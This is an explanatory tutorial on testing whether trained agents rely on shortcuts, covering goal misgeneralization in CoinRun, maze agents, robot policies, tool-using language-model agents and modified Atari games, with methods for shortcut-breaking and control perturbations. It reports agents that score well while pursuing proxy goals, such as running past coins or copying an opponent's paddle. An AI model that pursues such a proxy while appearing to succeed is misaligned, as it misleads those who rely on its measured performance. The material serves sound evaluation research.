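# Testing whether a trained agent relies on a shortcut

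## What a shortcut is and why success in training conditions cannot reveal it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Agents play video games, navigate mazes, move robot arms and, when a language model chooses the actions, carry out household or office tasks in text. Developers seldom write out what an agent should do in each situation. They train it, either by reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, or by having it imitate recorded demonstrations. Both methods favour whatever behaviour works in the training environment, and sometimes a behaviour works there because it follows a cue that merely accompanies the goal. Researchers call this a shortcut. An agent that relies on one can perform very well as long as the cue accompanies the goal, so a tester has to create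 situations where the two are separated.

A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the start of the company's online introduction to reinforcement learning, notes that people often say "policy" when they mean "agent", which does little harm. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting position until the agent succeeds, fails for good or runs out of time. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the intended task. In *Network Randomization* (2019), a paper that uses a coin-collecting video game, it is coins collected divided by levels played, so 460 coins in 500 levels is a success rate of 92%.

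Nominal conditions are an unmodified environment that matches the one the agent trained in. New levels still count as nominal if the same generator built them in the same way. For example, an agent might train in mazes with the exit always in the north-east corner, then be tested on 500 new mazes with the exit in that corner. A high score would show that the agent did not memorise particular mazes, but it would not show whether the agent heads for exits or for north-east corners.

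### Two rules with the same score

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Its toy example uses a small neural network, rather than an agent, to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorts new pictures with the same layout, but it does no better than random guessing when the shapes appear in other positions, because it learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

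At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three correctly classify any picture that follows the training pattern. The pixel rule fails when the shapes vary in size, and the position rule fails when they move, but the shape rule works in both cases. Shape is the right rule because of the task people have in mind, not because of anything in the pictures. A shortcut is a cue or rule that succeeds in training only because it coincides there with what the task requires.

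Suppose one policy heads for the goal and another follows the cue, but both choose the same action for every observation that comes up in training. If they start from the same position and encounter the same random events, they make the same first move, reach the same second observation, make the same move again, and so on to the end. The two episodes and their rewards are identical, so running more episodes of this kind cannot distinguish the policies.

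The argument does not require policies to make identical moves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a looser condition. A proxy goal is another goal that rewards similar behaviour to the true goal during training, and a level is non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Two policies may take different routes through such a level, but a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward there, so training on the level does not push it towards the true goal.

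When the score does not decide which rule an agent learns, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point to the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and to random effects such as the initial parameter values. The problem is not limited to agents. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports cases from medical imaging, language processing and genomics in which one training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

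Collecting more data of the same sort does not help either. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in robots that act on camera images and spoken-style instructions. If every demonstration with a bowl shows someone picking it up, the word "bowl" predicts a grasp as well as the full sentence does, and a robot told to "push the bowl" may grasp it anyway. In further demonstrations with the same pairing, the word and the sentence still predict the same action, so task success can rise while the robot keeps relying on the shortcut.

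ALFWorld tests language-model agents on household tasks played as text, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits places such as cabinets and drawers in a fixed order, based on how often the wanted object was in each during the training games, and checks only whether the object is there. The script solved all 134 unseen games, while the benchmark's own hand-coded expert solves 90.3%. They also blanked out every observation for a trained agent with a success rate of 91.8%. It still solved 74.6%, helped by the list of currently permitted actions, which reveals what is within reach. From the 91.8% alone, no one could have told whether the agent was reading its observations carefully or relying on a good search routine and the hints in the action list.

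### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provides the early demonstration with trained agents that most people still cite. It used CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) originally introduced to test whether agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward.

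Langosco and colleagues trained their agent from screen pixels on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the agent reached it competently. They then placed the coin at a random accessible spot in each level and changed nothing else. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

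The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting coins. But on the training levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward, and the agent had apparently learned something like "go right". Determining exactly what it learned takes further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain the phenomenon.

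An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate with moved coins is well above zero even if the coin has no influence on it. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed how often a policy would collect the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin may have influenced it weakly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and ran the trained agent in levels where the coin was invisible. It earned nearly the same rewards as it did with a visible coin, which suggests that almost all of its successes were accidental.

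Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show how misleading a raw success rate can be in *CoinRun*. Their standard agent, trained with the coin at the right, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that chose at random among three rightward moves and jumps collected it 55.50% of the time, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had even partly learned to seek coins.

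The remaining gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, since with 50,000 levels the standard error of the agent's score is only about 0.2 points. But the gap may have nothing to do with the coin. The trained agent also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer reaches more coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The invisible-coin comparison by Shah and colleagues is a cleaner test because the same agent plays in both conditions, so its skill cancels out.

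Langosco and colleagues also asked how much variety in training it takes to remove the failure. They trained several agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of just 2% brought a large improvement, and larger shares helped further. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which running to the right often earned nothing.

In other settings, 2% may not be enough. In the same paper, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found that in CoinRun, spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to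 find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why a small share of levels that separate the proxy from the true goal doesn't guarantee that training will avoid the proxy. If each level's reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 2% of levels separate the two goals, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so it loses at most 0.02 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may therefore produce the proxy policy. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. In CoinRun, 2% was evidently usually enough to prevent it.

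It is also hard to predict which cue an agent will rely on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Their agents' choices were fairly consistent, and shape tended to matter more than colour. Since these two sets of maze agents had opposite leanings, the only way to find out which cue a given agent relies on is to test that agent.

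### Losing the skill or keeping it and missing the goal

A fall in success after a change to the environment can be a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any target, or a goal failure, in which it acts competently towards the wrong one. Langosco and Shah and their colleagues call the second kind goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and a goal failure when it missed the coin and reached the end. They took the capability count from training-type levels and the goal count from levels with moved coins, so the two frequencies describe different episodes and should not be added.

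Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner from sphere to sphere, collecting repeated penalties and scoring worse than if it had stood still. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that keeps its skills can do more damage than one that has lost them.

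Shah and colleagues also count a failure as a goal failure only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the changed environment, and a tester should do the same. If the moved coin lay on a ledge too high for the agent to reach, running past it would not show what the agent pursues.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode). A device model describes the system as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent model describes it by the reward function it optimises. Each model assigns the observed trajectory τ a probability, averaged over many possible devices or reward functions. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and, on average over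 its trajectories, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

They tested this on artificial trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid, with one candidate reward function for each accessible square. For trajectories that led to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model. A lower value means a better explanation, and the gap of 15.9 makes the trajectory about eight million times more probable under the agent model. For trajectories that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability that an agent had produced them was about 7%.

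The difficult term is the agent model, which gives the probability of a given trajectory for an agent that pursues reward R. One way to estimate this is to train an agent on R, let it run, and see how probable the trajectory is. Langosco and colleagues call this intractable in practice, because the probability then depends on a whole reinforcement learning algorithm and the model it trains. It would require training an agent for every candidate reward function, and a single training run in their experiments took roughly 30 hours on a graphics processor. In the grid, they instead used a simple policy that heads for the candidate square but makes a random move some of the time.

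Even with a stand-in, they concede, a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The other half of the definition is also loose, because it never specifies what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. For a game, a robot or a language-model agent of any substantial size, testers use a verbal version of the distinction and look at what the agent did.

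The test follows a fixed order. The tester states the suspected shortcut and how an agent relying on it would behave. The tester then changes the environment so that the cue no longer indicates the goal but the task stays solvable, and adds comparison changes that preserve the link between cue and goal. The agent plays matched episodes in the original and changed environments. The tester measures how far success falls, checks that success in the original environment was high enough for a fall to be meaningful, and sorts the failures by what the agent did instead before reaching a verdict.

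## Stating the suspected shortcut and what it predicts

A suspicion such as "the agent may not be looking for the goal" is too vague to test, because almost any failure would fit it. A testable version specifies the cue, the decision it influences and what the agent will do when the cue and the goal are separated. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built mazes in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in most training levels the cheese is on the same square as a dish. One testable claim is that an agent trained in these mazes heads for the dish, and so will pass the cheese by when the two are in different places.

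### Auditing the cues

The tester begins by listing whatever accompanies the goal in the training data: its position, colour and shape, nearby objects, words in the instruction, the camera angle, and the events that usually come just before success. Some cues are easy to overlook because they are necessary steps towards the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless.

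The list should cover what reaches the agent, which may differ from what a person sees. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line. The software shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. They noticed that this made lines invisible about 50% of the time, but gems only about 20%. Some of the apparent preference for the gem could have come from the agent not seeing the line.

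The next step is to count both how often the cheese is on a dish and how often a dish has the cheese on it. If the cheese is on a dish in 980 of 1,000 training levels, it is somewhere else in the other 20. But if every level also contains four empty dishes, an agent that picks a dish at random finds the cheese only about one time in five, so "go to a dish" is a poor rule even though the cheese is nearly always on one.

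For cues with several values, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) use normalised mutual information, 2·I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and I(u,v) is how much learning the cue v reduces uncertainty about the task factor u. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. With two equally common tasks and two equally common camera positions, it is 1 when task and camera always match, 0.53 when they match 90% of the time and 0.28 when they match 80% of the time.

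Camera position strongly affected which instruction a robot policy carried out. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, and success on mismatched pairings of instruction and viewpoint rose from 20% to 75%. If the three objects had equal numbers of demonstrations, the measure would have fallen only from 1 to about 0.52, so behaviour can improve while the measure is still well above zero.

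The normalised figure can also mislead. Suppose one batch of data has four viewpoints and four object positions, a second batch has four other viewpoints and four other positions, and all are equally common. The normalised figure is then only one third, even though the viewpoint always identifies which batch's positions apply. The raw counts are therefore worth keeping next to it.

A more direct audit is to train a second policy on the cue alone. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots by training a policy on camera images without instructions, using the four task sets of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In three of the sets, each scene has only one task, and the policy without instructions succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for a policy that received them. In the fourth set, where a scene can have several tasks, the policy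 without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the policy with them.

High scores on the first three sets are therefore almost no evidence that a robot follows instructions. They also aren't evidence that it ignores instructions, because the full policy, which trained on all four sets, could hardly have reached 97.4% on the fourth without using the instruction. An audit finds cues that an agent could rely on, but a test is needed to show whether a particular agent does.

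### When the evidence adds nothing

Liu and colleagues, in their work on a robot training method called PerturBot, give a condition under which a shortcut can form. Let d be a decision the agent must make, e the evidence that ought to settle it, and s the suspected cue. The conditional mutual information I(d; e | s) measures how much, on average, the evidence reduces uncertainty about the decision once the cue is known. If it is zero across the successful demonstrations, a policy that uses only the cue can predict the demonstrated decisions as well as one that also uses the evidence. Training a policy to imitate those demonstrations then does not favor using the evidence.

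The quantity I(d; e | s) equals I(d; e) − R, where I(d; e) is how much the evidence reveals about the decision on its own, and R, the redundancy, is the part of this that the cue already supplies. The difference can be zero because both terms are zero, or because the cue already supplies everything the evidence reveals about the decision.

One is collinearity, where the cue duplicates the evidence and R is about as large as I(d; e). Suppose a dataset has 100 demonstrations, 50 of picking up a bowl and 50 of pushing a block. There is one bit of uncertainty about whether to pick up or push. The verb in the instruction removes it, but so does the noun, so R is one bit and the verb adds nothing to what the noun provides. If 10 of the bowl demonstrations were pushes and 10 of the block demonstrations were pick-ups, the noun would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty for the verb to remove. Liu and colleagues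 also give a visual case, in which the target fills the wrist camera's view because the human operator is reaching for it, so "approach the most prominent object" matches "approach the named object".

The other is degeneracy, where the decision never varies in the data, so no evidence can improve the prediction of it. In successful demonstrations, the gripper always lifts after closing on an object. A robot trained on them may lift even when it has closed on nothing, since it has no example of stopping to look and reopening the gripper.

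This difference affects what a failure means. If a robot has pushed other objects, it should be able to push a bowl, so grasping the bowl instead is informative. But a robot that lifts an empty gripper may have no other behaviour available. When the data are degenerate, the tester should first confirm that the agent can perform the alternative.

A shortcut need not form even when I(d; e | s) is zero. In the first version of the bowl example, the noun adds no information once the verb is known, so the data favour neither word. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that robots often neglect the instruction because a demonstration supplies a new image and action at every frame but only one sentence, which leaves the language in the training data far less varied than the images. Lian and colleagues note that the information instruction and action share,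 given the scene, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. A tester can estimate this limit before training anything, and it is zero where each scene has one task.

### How strong a cue has to be

Most real cues have exceptions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues of known strength to see how many exceptions prevent a shortcut. Their agent was a seven-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from code. In each training run, they added one irrelevant piece of text to the questions of one type, such as a label imitating an entry in a web index. They gave the agent each test question with and without the text and compared how often it used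 the tool the question did not need.

After training with the web-index label on factual questions, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems that carried the label and 0.9% of the same problems without it. For an agent trained without any cue, the label raised the search rate by only 1.4 percentage points. The unnecessary searches barely affected accuracy, which was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. A prediction about the success rate alone would have missed this shortcut almost entirely, so the written claim should name the behaviour that the shortcut is expected to change.

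Yang and colleagues varied the strength of another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The table gives the increase in searches when the cue was present.

| Share of cue-bearing training questions that went with search | Extra searches, harder mathematics (points) | Extra searches, grade-school mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
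| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

At 50% the cue doesn't predict which tool the agent needs, so the 2.1 points there are probably noise. The drop between 80% and 70% is much larger. These results come from one cue and one training run per setting, so the exact threshold could easily shift with another random seed.

How often a cue must hold before an agent relies on it varies between environments. In two of the three mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until it differed from the true goal in about 10% of levels. In the maze with the cheese and the dish, a difference in 1% of levels was enough to prevent this. A cue that held 90% of the time therefore did little harm in any of these mazes, but a cue of about that strength clearly changed the tool-using agent's behaviour. The audit can help a tester decide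 which cues to test first, but a figure below 80% is not a reason to rule one out.

Other factors mattered besides strength. When Yang and colleagues put code-like labels on the mathematics problems instead, Python use on factual questions did not rise comparably. During training, the agent's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on mathematics. The researchers conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one tool the agent mastered and one it did not. The labels' meaning also mattered, since code-like labels on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

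### Rival descriptions of one cue

An audit can establish that the coin in a CoinRun level appears with something else at the right-hand end, but several rules are consistent with that finding. The agent that ran past the moved coin might have learned to move right, or to move to the tall wall at the end of the level. Moving the coin cannot distinguish these two rules, because both take the agent to the same place.

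Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether their agent had learned "move right" or "move to the wall". An agent looking for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 episodes in which their agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, which fits "move right" and rules out "move to the wall".

They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who inferred the shortcut from the critic would have stated it as "move to the wall", which does not correctly describe what the agent does.

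The claim under test should be about one particular trained agent, because the random seed alone can change what an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the yellow gem maze in a simpler form and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed. Most of them chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem, so "the agent prefers yellow" was not an adequate description. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. The agents that had learned to use the green channel apparently went for green objects.

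A robot may be using either of two shortcuts. The policy may choose its action from the scene and ignore the instruction, as Lian and colleagues suspect. Or the instruction may trigger a familiar movement regardless of where the target now is, an explanation that *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines. Moving the target may not distinguish the two, because the arm may go to the old spot in either case. The tester can instead leave the scene alone and give the instruction for another trained task. A robot that ignores instructions will then repeat the old task, while one that retrieves familiar movements will switch to the new one.

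### Writing the predictions down

Before running any episodes, the tester should write down the claim and its rivals, the behaviour each predicts, and the result that would count against each. It is too easy to find a cue afterwards that fits whatever the agent did. Testing many cues makes this worse. If a tester tries 20 cues that have no effect, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Writing predictions down also helps the tester notice when rival explanations predict the same behaviour, which makes the test useless, while the test is still easy to change.

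The predictions should allow for accidental successes like those in CoinRun. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek hid one of two objects from an agent, it still stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the other.

The table lists predictions for the cheese and the dish, assuming the maze stays solvable. Removing the dish is the weakest of the three changes, because an agent that depends on the dish may then behave like one that cannot solve mazes. Moving the dish makes it a decoy, a suspected cue placed away from the goal, and gives an agent that follows it somewhere to go. Not every cue allows all three changes. For instance, a tester cannot remove "right" from a CoinRun level but can move the coin.

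| Change | Agent that uses the cheese | Agent that follows the dish | Agent that cannot solve the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish removed, cheese left in place | Reaches the cheese about as often as before | Searches without direction, stops, or follows some other cue; finds the cheese mostly by accident | Fails, without heading reliably for anything |
| Dish moved away from the cheese | Reaches the cheese and ignores the dish | Goes efficiently to the dish and passes the cheese by | Reaches neither reliably |
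| Second dish added elsewhere, first left under the cheese | Reaches the cheese and ignores the extra dish | Goes to either dish, perhaps the nearer one; succeeds about half the time if neither is easier to reach | Reaches neither dish reliably |

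## Designing a perturbation that breaks the shortcut without making the task harder

Testing whether the mouse follows the dish rather than the cheese requires changing the maze, but a trained agent may do worse after a change that has nothing to do with the dish, so the tester needs two kinds of perturbation. A shortcut-breaking perturbation separates the suspected cue from the goal while leaving the task solvable. A control perturbation changes the image by about as much but keeps the link between cue and goal intact. If the agent fails when the dish is moved away from the cheese, but still succeeds when a dish-sized patch of wall changes colour, it probably relies on the dish.

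### Ways to separate the cue from the goal

The simplest edit is to delete the cue, in this case the dish. If success then collapses, the agent may have been relying on the dish, or it may have faltered only because an empty square in that position is unfamiliar from training. Swapping the dish for another object of the same size helps, because something still occupies the square.

The tester can also move either the goal or the cue. Langosco and colleagues moved the goal in CoinRun. This changes the task a little, since a coin in the middle of a level is closer to the start but may need a jump that the agent rarely practised. In the cheese maze, the tester can move the dish, which is the cue, and leave the cheese where it is. The route to the cheese stays the same length, so an agent that looks for cheese has no reason to do worse. Moving the cue is therefore usually better, but some cues,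 such as "the right-hand end", cannot move. The tester then has to move the goal, ideally to places that are no harder to reach than the old one.

Clumsiness can't easily explain why an agent would cross the maze to a decoy, such as a dish with no cheese on it. But the agent will sometimes reach the decoy by accident, and how often depends on where the decoy is. To allow for this, the tester can replay the same mazes with an invisible object on the decoy's square, as with the invisible coin in CoinRun. If the agent reaches the visible decoy in 60% of episodes and the invisible object in 20%, the decoy's appearance accounts for about 40 percentage points of the visit rate.

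When the goal has two properties that always occur together in training, the tester can split them between two objects and let the agent choose. For example, the agent trained on a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Neither choice is correct, so the test measures a preference rather than a success rate, and the result applies only to the colours and shapes tested. Each object should also appear alone in some episodes, because an agent that always picks the gem may be unable to recognise a red line.

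The tester can make the task easier by removing an obstacle, slowing an enemy or weakening an opponent. If the agent does worse on the easier version, difficulty cannot be the reason. This approach works even when nobody knows which cue the agent relies on, though in that case it doesn't reveal the cue.

### Checking the change

A perturbed task has to be solvable. For a maze, a route-finding program can confirm that a path to the goal exists, but that may not be enough when there are two objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that dead ends in the original gem and line mazes sometimes made it impossible to reach one object without stepping on the other, so they rewrote the maze generator to avoid them.

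Few games have a route-finder, but the tester can train a new agent on the changed version and see how well it does. This is now fast for games on the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console whose games are a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 45 of these games to run on graphics processors. On 15 of them, agents that learned from pixels took an average of 32 minutes to complete 100 million training steps on one processor. A high score shows that the changed version is solvable and indicates how many points it offers, but a low score is ambiguous because the training may have failed.

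The goal must also remain visible to the agent. In the standard set-up that *JAXtari* uses, the agent receives a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels, made from a colour screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so recolouring an object may change that picture much less than it seems to. The usual conversion is grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, where each colour runs from 0 to 255. A pure red of 255 and a pure green of 130 both become a grey of 76. A person would see red change to green, but the agent would receive an identical picture, so its unchanged score would not show that it ignores colour cues.

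Shrinking the picture can cause similar trouble. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, one variant narrows the paddle to 4 pixels, which leaves about 2 in the agent's view. Some other variants hide information. In the space shooter Beamrider, one covers the upper two thirds of the screen with fog, and another draws all enemy types as the same white saucer. An agent that has learned to treat enemy types differently may do worse on the second variant because it removes evidence the agent was right to use. The tester should save and inspect the exact pictures that reach the agent.

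The rule for earning reward should also stay the same. *JAXtari* includes variants that break this condition on purpose, such as a version of the shooting game Asteroids that penalises shooting. An agent with no chance to learn about the penalty will keep shooting, so the tester can't use its lower score to judge whether it relies on a shortcut. *JAXtari* warns that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommends reporting results separately for visual changes, changes to the game's dynamics, changes to the reward, simplifications and harder variants.

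Even if a perturbation keeps the same rule for earning points, it may leave the agent fewer chances to earn them. A designer can partly make up for this, as in one game about robbing banks. In the original, robbing a bank brings out a police car, which the player can destroy with dynamite for points. In the variant without police, new banks appear automatically, so the player can still earn points from robberies, though not from police cars.

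The design also needs a control perturbation that differs as little as possible from the shortcut-breaking one. In Kangaroo, monkeys throw coconuts at the player. *JAXtari* suggests replacing each coconut with a slightly larger fireball, which changes both appearance and size. An agent that stops dodging might not recognise the fireball, or might recognise it but misjudge its size. Testing a coconut-sized fireball and a fireball-sized coconut would separate these explanations.

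Controls matter because many agents are fragile in general. In the *JAXtari* experiments, swapping the pictures of objects broke pixel-based agents in several games, although the gameplay stayed the same. Without a control, a tester could easily mistake this fragility for reliance on the cue the perturbation was meant to break.

### The Pong agent and its opponent

HackAtari is a collection of modified Atari games for tests of this kind. The original games are closed programs, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory while a game runs. This works well for removing things, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo, but it cannot move Kangaroo's ladders because the game doesn't keep their positions in that memory. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced the tool with 50 variations on 16 games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) later used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning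 Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* to test whether trained agents could cope with simpler versions of their games.

In Pong, two paddles face each other across the screen, and each can move only up and down to return a ball. The computer moves its paddle to follow the ball's height, so a trained agent can put its own paddle in roughly the right place by matching the height of the computer's paddle, without using the ball's height. In the normal game, matching the computer's paddle and following the ball usually lead to the same move.

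Researchers often study what an agent uses with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect its choice of action. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary of several papers from the same group, reports that Pong agents can have a perfect score, choose the right actions and produce maps that look sensible. Even a map that highlights the ball doesn't confirm that the agent tracks it, because the map shows only which parts of the picture matter, not what information the agent takes from them. An agent could use the ball to tell when a shot is coming and the opponent's paddle to decide how high to go. The map would then highlight the ball even though the ball's height played no part in the decision.

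HackAtari's "lazy" opponent separates the height of the opponent's paddle from the height of the ball. After the opponent returns the ball, the software keeps writing the paddle's old position back into memory, so the paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball's movement, the agent's controls and the scoring rule don't change, and the opponent is, if anything, easier to beat. But the agents performed worse and chose strange actions. According to the TU Darmstadt summary, this finding comes from a 2024 paper by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

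This is strong evidence that the agents relied on the opponent, since the variant passes the checks on solvability, visibility and reward. But the frozen paddle alone cannot rule out that any odd behaviour by the opponent would have hurt their performance. Two more changes would help. The first is a control that draws the opponent's paddle slightly to one side, which keeps its height matched to the ball's. If the paddle is 2 pixels wide and 6 tall in the agent's view, moving it 2 pixels sideways changes up to 24 pixels, as many as moving it 6 pixels higher. The second change draws the paddle a fixed distance above the ball. This tests the shortcut more precisely, because an agent that copies the paddle should miss in a predictable direction.

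| Change to the opponent's paddle | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that copies the paddle | Agent that any odd picture upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still after returning the ball | Plays as before | Moves towards the still paddle's height and misses balls that go elsewhere | Plays worse |
| Appears slightly to one side, still level with the ball | Plays as before | Plays as before | Plays worse |
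| Appears a fixed distance above the ball | Plays as before | Tends to miss by going too high | Plays worse, with no consistent direction |

*JAXtari* makes such tests easier because it calculates the game and draws the picture in separate steps. A tester could freeze the opponent's paddle in the picture while the paddle in the game keeps moving. The opponent would play exactly as well as before, and the same actions by the agent would move the ball in the same way.

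### Does a fall on an easier game prove a shortcut?

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested many games besides Pong, using agents with several learning algorithms and network designs, and found large drops in performance on simplified games throughout. Agents that received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels adapted better but still did not match people, which suggests that unfamiliar pictures are only part of the problem.

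*JAXtari* later found the same pattern with agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers trained three agents for each of 15 games and ran each for ten episodes per variant. Performance fell on most variants, including simplifications, and rarely improved.

Most robustness tests make a task harder, so when an agent does worse, the cause may only be the extra difficulty. People also struggle when enemies get faster or the screen gets foggier. Simplifications are meant to avoid this problem. If a variant is no harder and the agent still does worse, the agent probably relied on some feature of the original game that the task didn't require. This argument depends on showing that the variants are no harder, and Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues used a study of human players on 15 games to do so.

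The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134, and it had not been revised as of January 2026. If each person played one game and participants were split evenly among the games, either number would mean about nine people per game. That is enough to notice if a variant baffles people, but not to detect a modest drop in scores. *JAXtari* includes no new human study.

People kept up their performance on many of the variants, but their scores fell on Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. A drop in an agent's score on a Ms. Pac-Man variant that people found harder is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. This is a good reason to do the human study and to report results game by game, since an average over 15 games mixes the variants that people handled well with the ones they did not.

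A bigger problem is that some of the simplified games offer fewer points. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a baby kangaroo and can also score by punching monkeys. In *JAXtari*'s sample code for removing the monkeys, the function that controls them always returns zero points. A Seaquest variant without enemies has the same problem, because the player's submarine earns points by shooting them.

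Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points from hitting monkeys and 500 from everything else. If the monkeys are removed, it could play just as well as before and still lose two thirds of its score. HackAtari's formula for performance change subtracts a random agent's score in each version, but this would not correct for the lost points if a random agent rarely hits a monkey. The tester could instead compare the points from other sources in both versions, or count how often the agent reaches the baby.

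An agent might also stay on the ground floor punching monkeys and never learn to climb. *JAXtari* calls this a shortcut that the variant without monkeys can reveal. But punching really did produce reward during training. If the task is to score points, the agent solved it in a way that the variant no longer allows, and if the task is to rescue the baby, the scoring rule rewarded the wrong behaviour. Either way, the agent did not need to mistake a cue for the source of its reward, unlike the Pong agent, which apparently did so when it copied the opponent's paddle.

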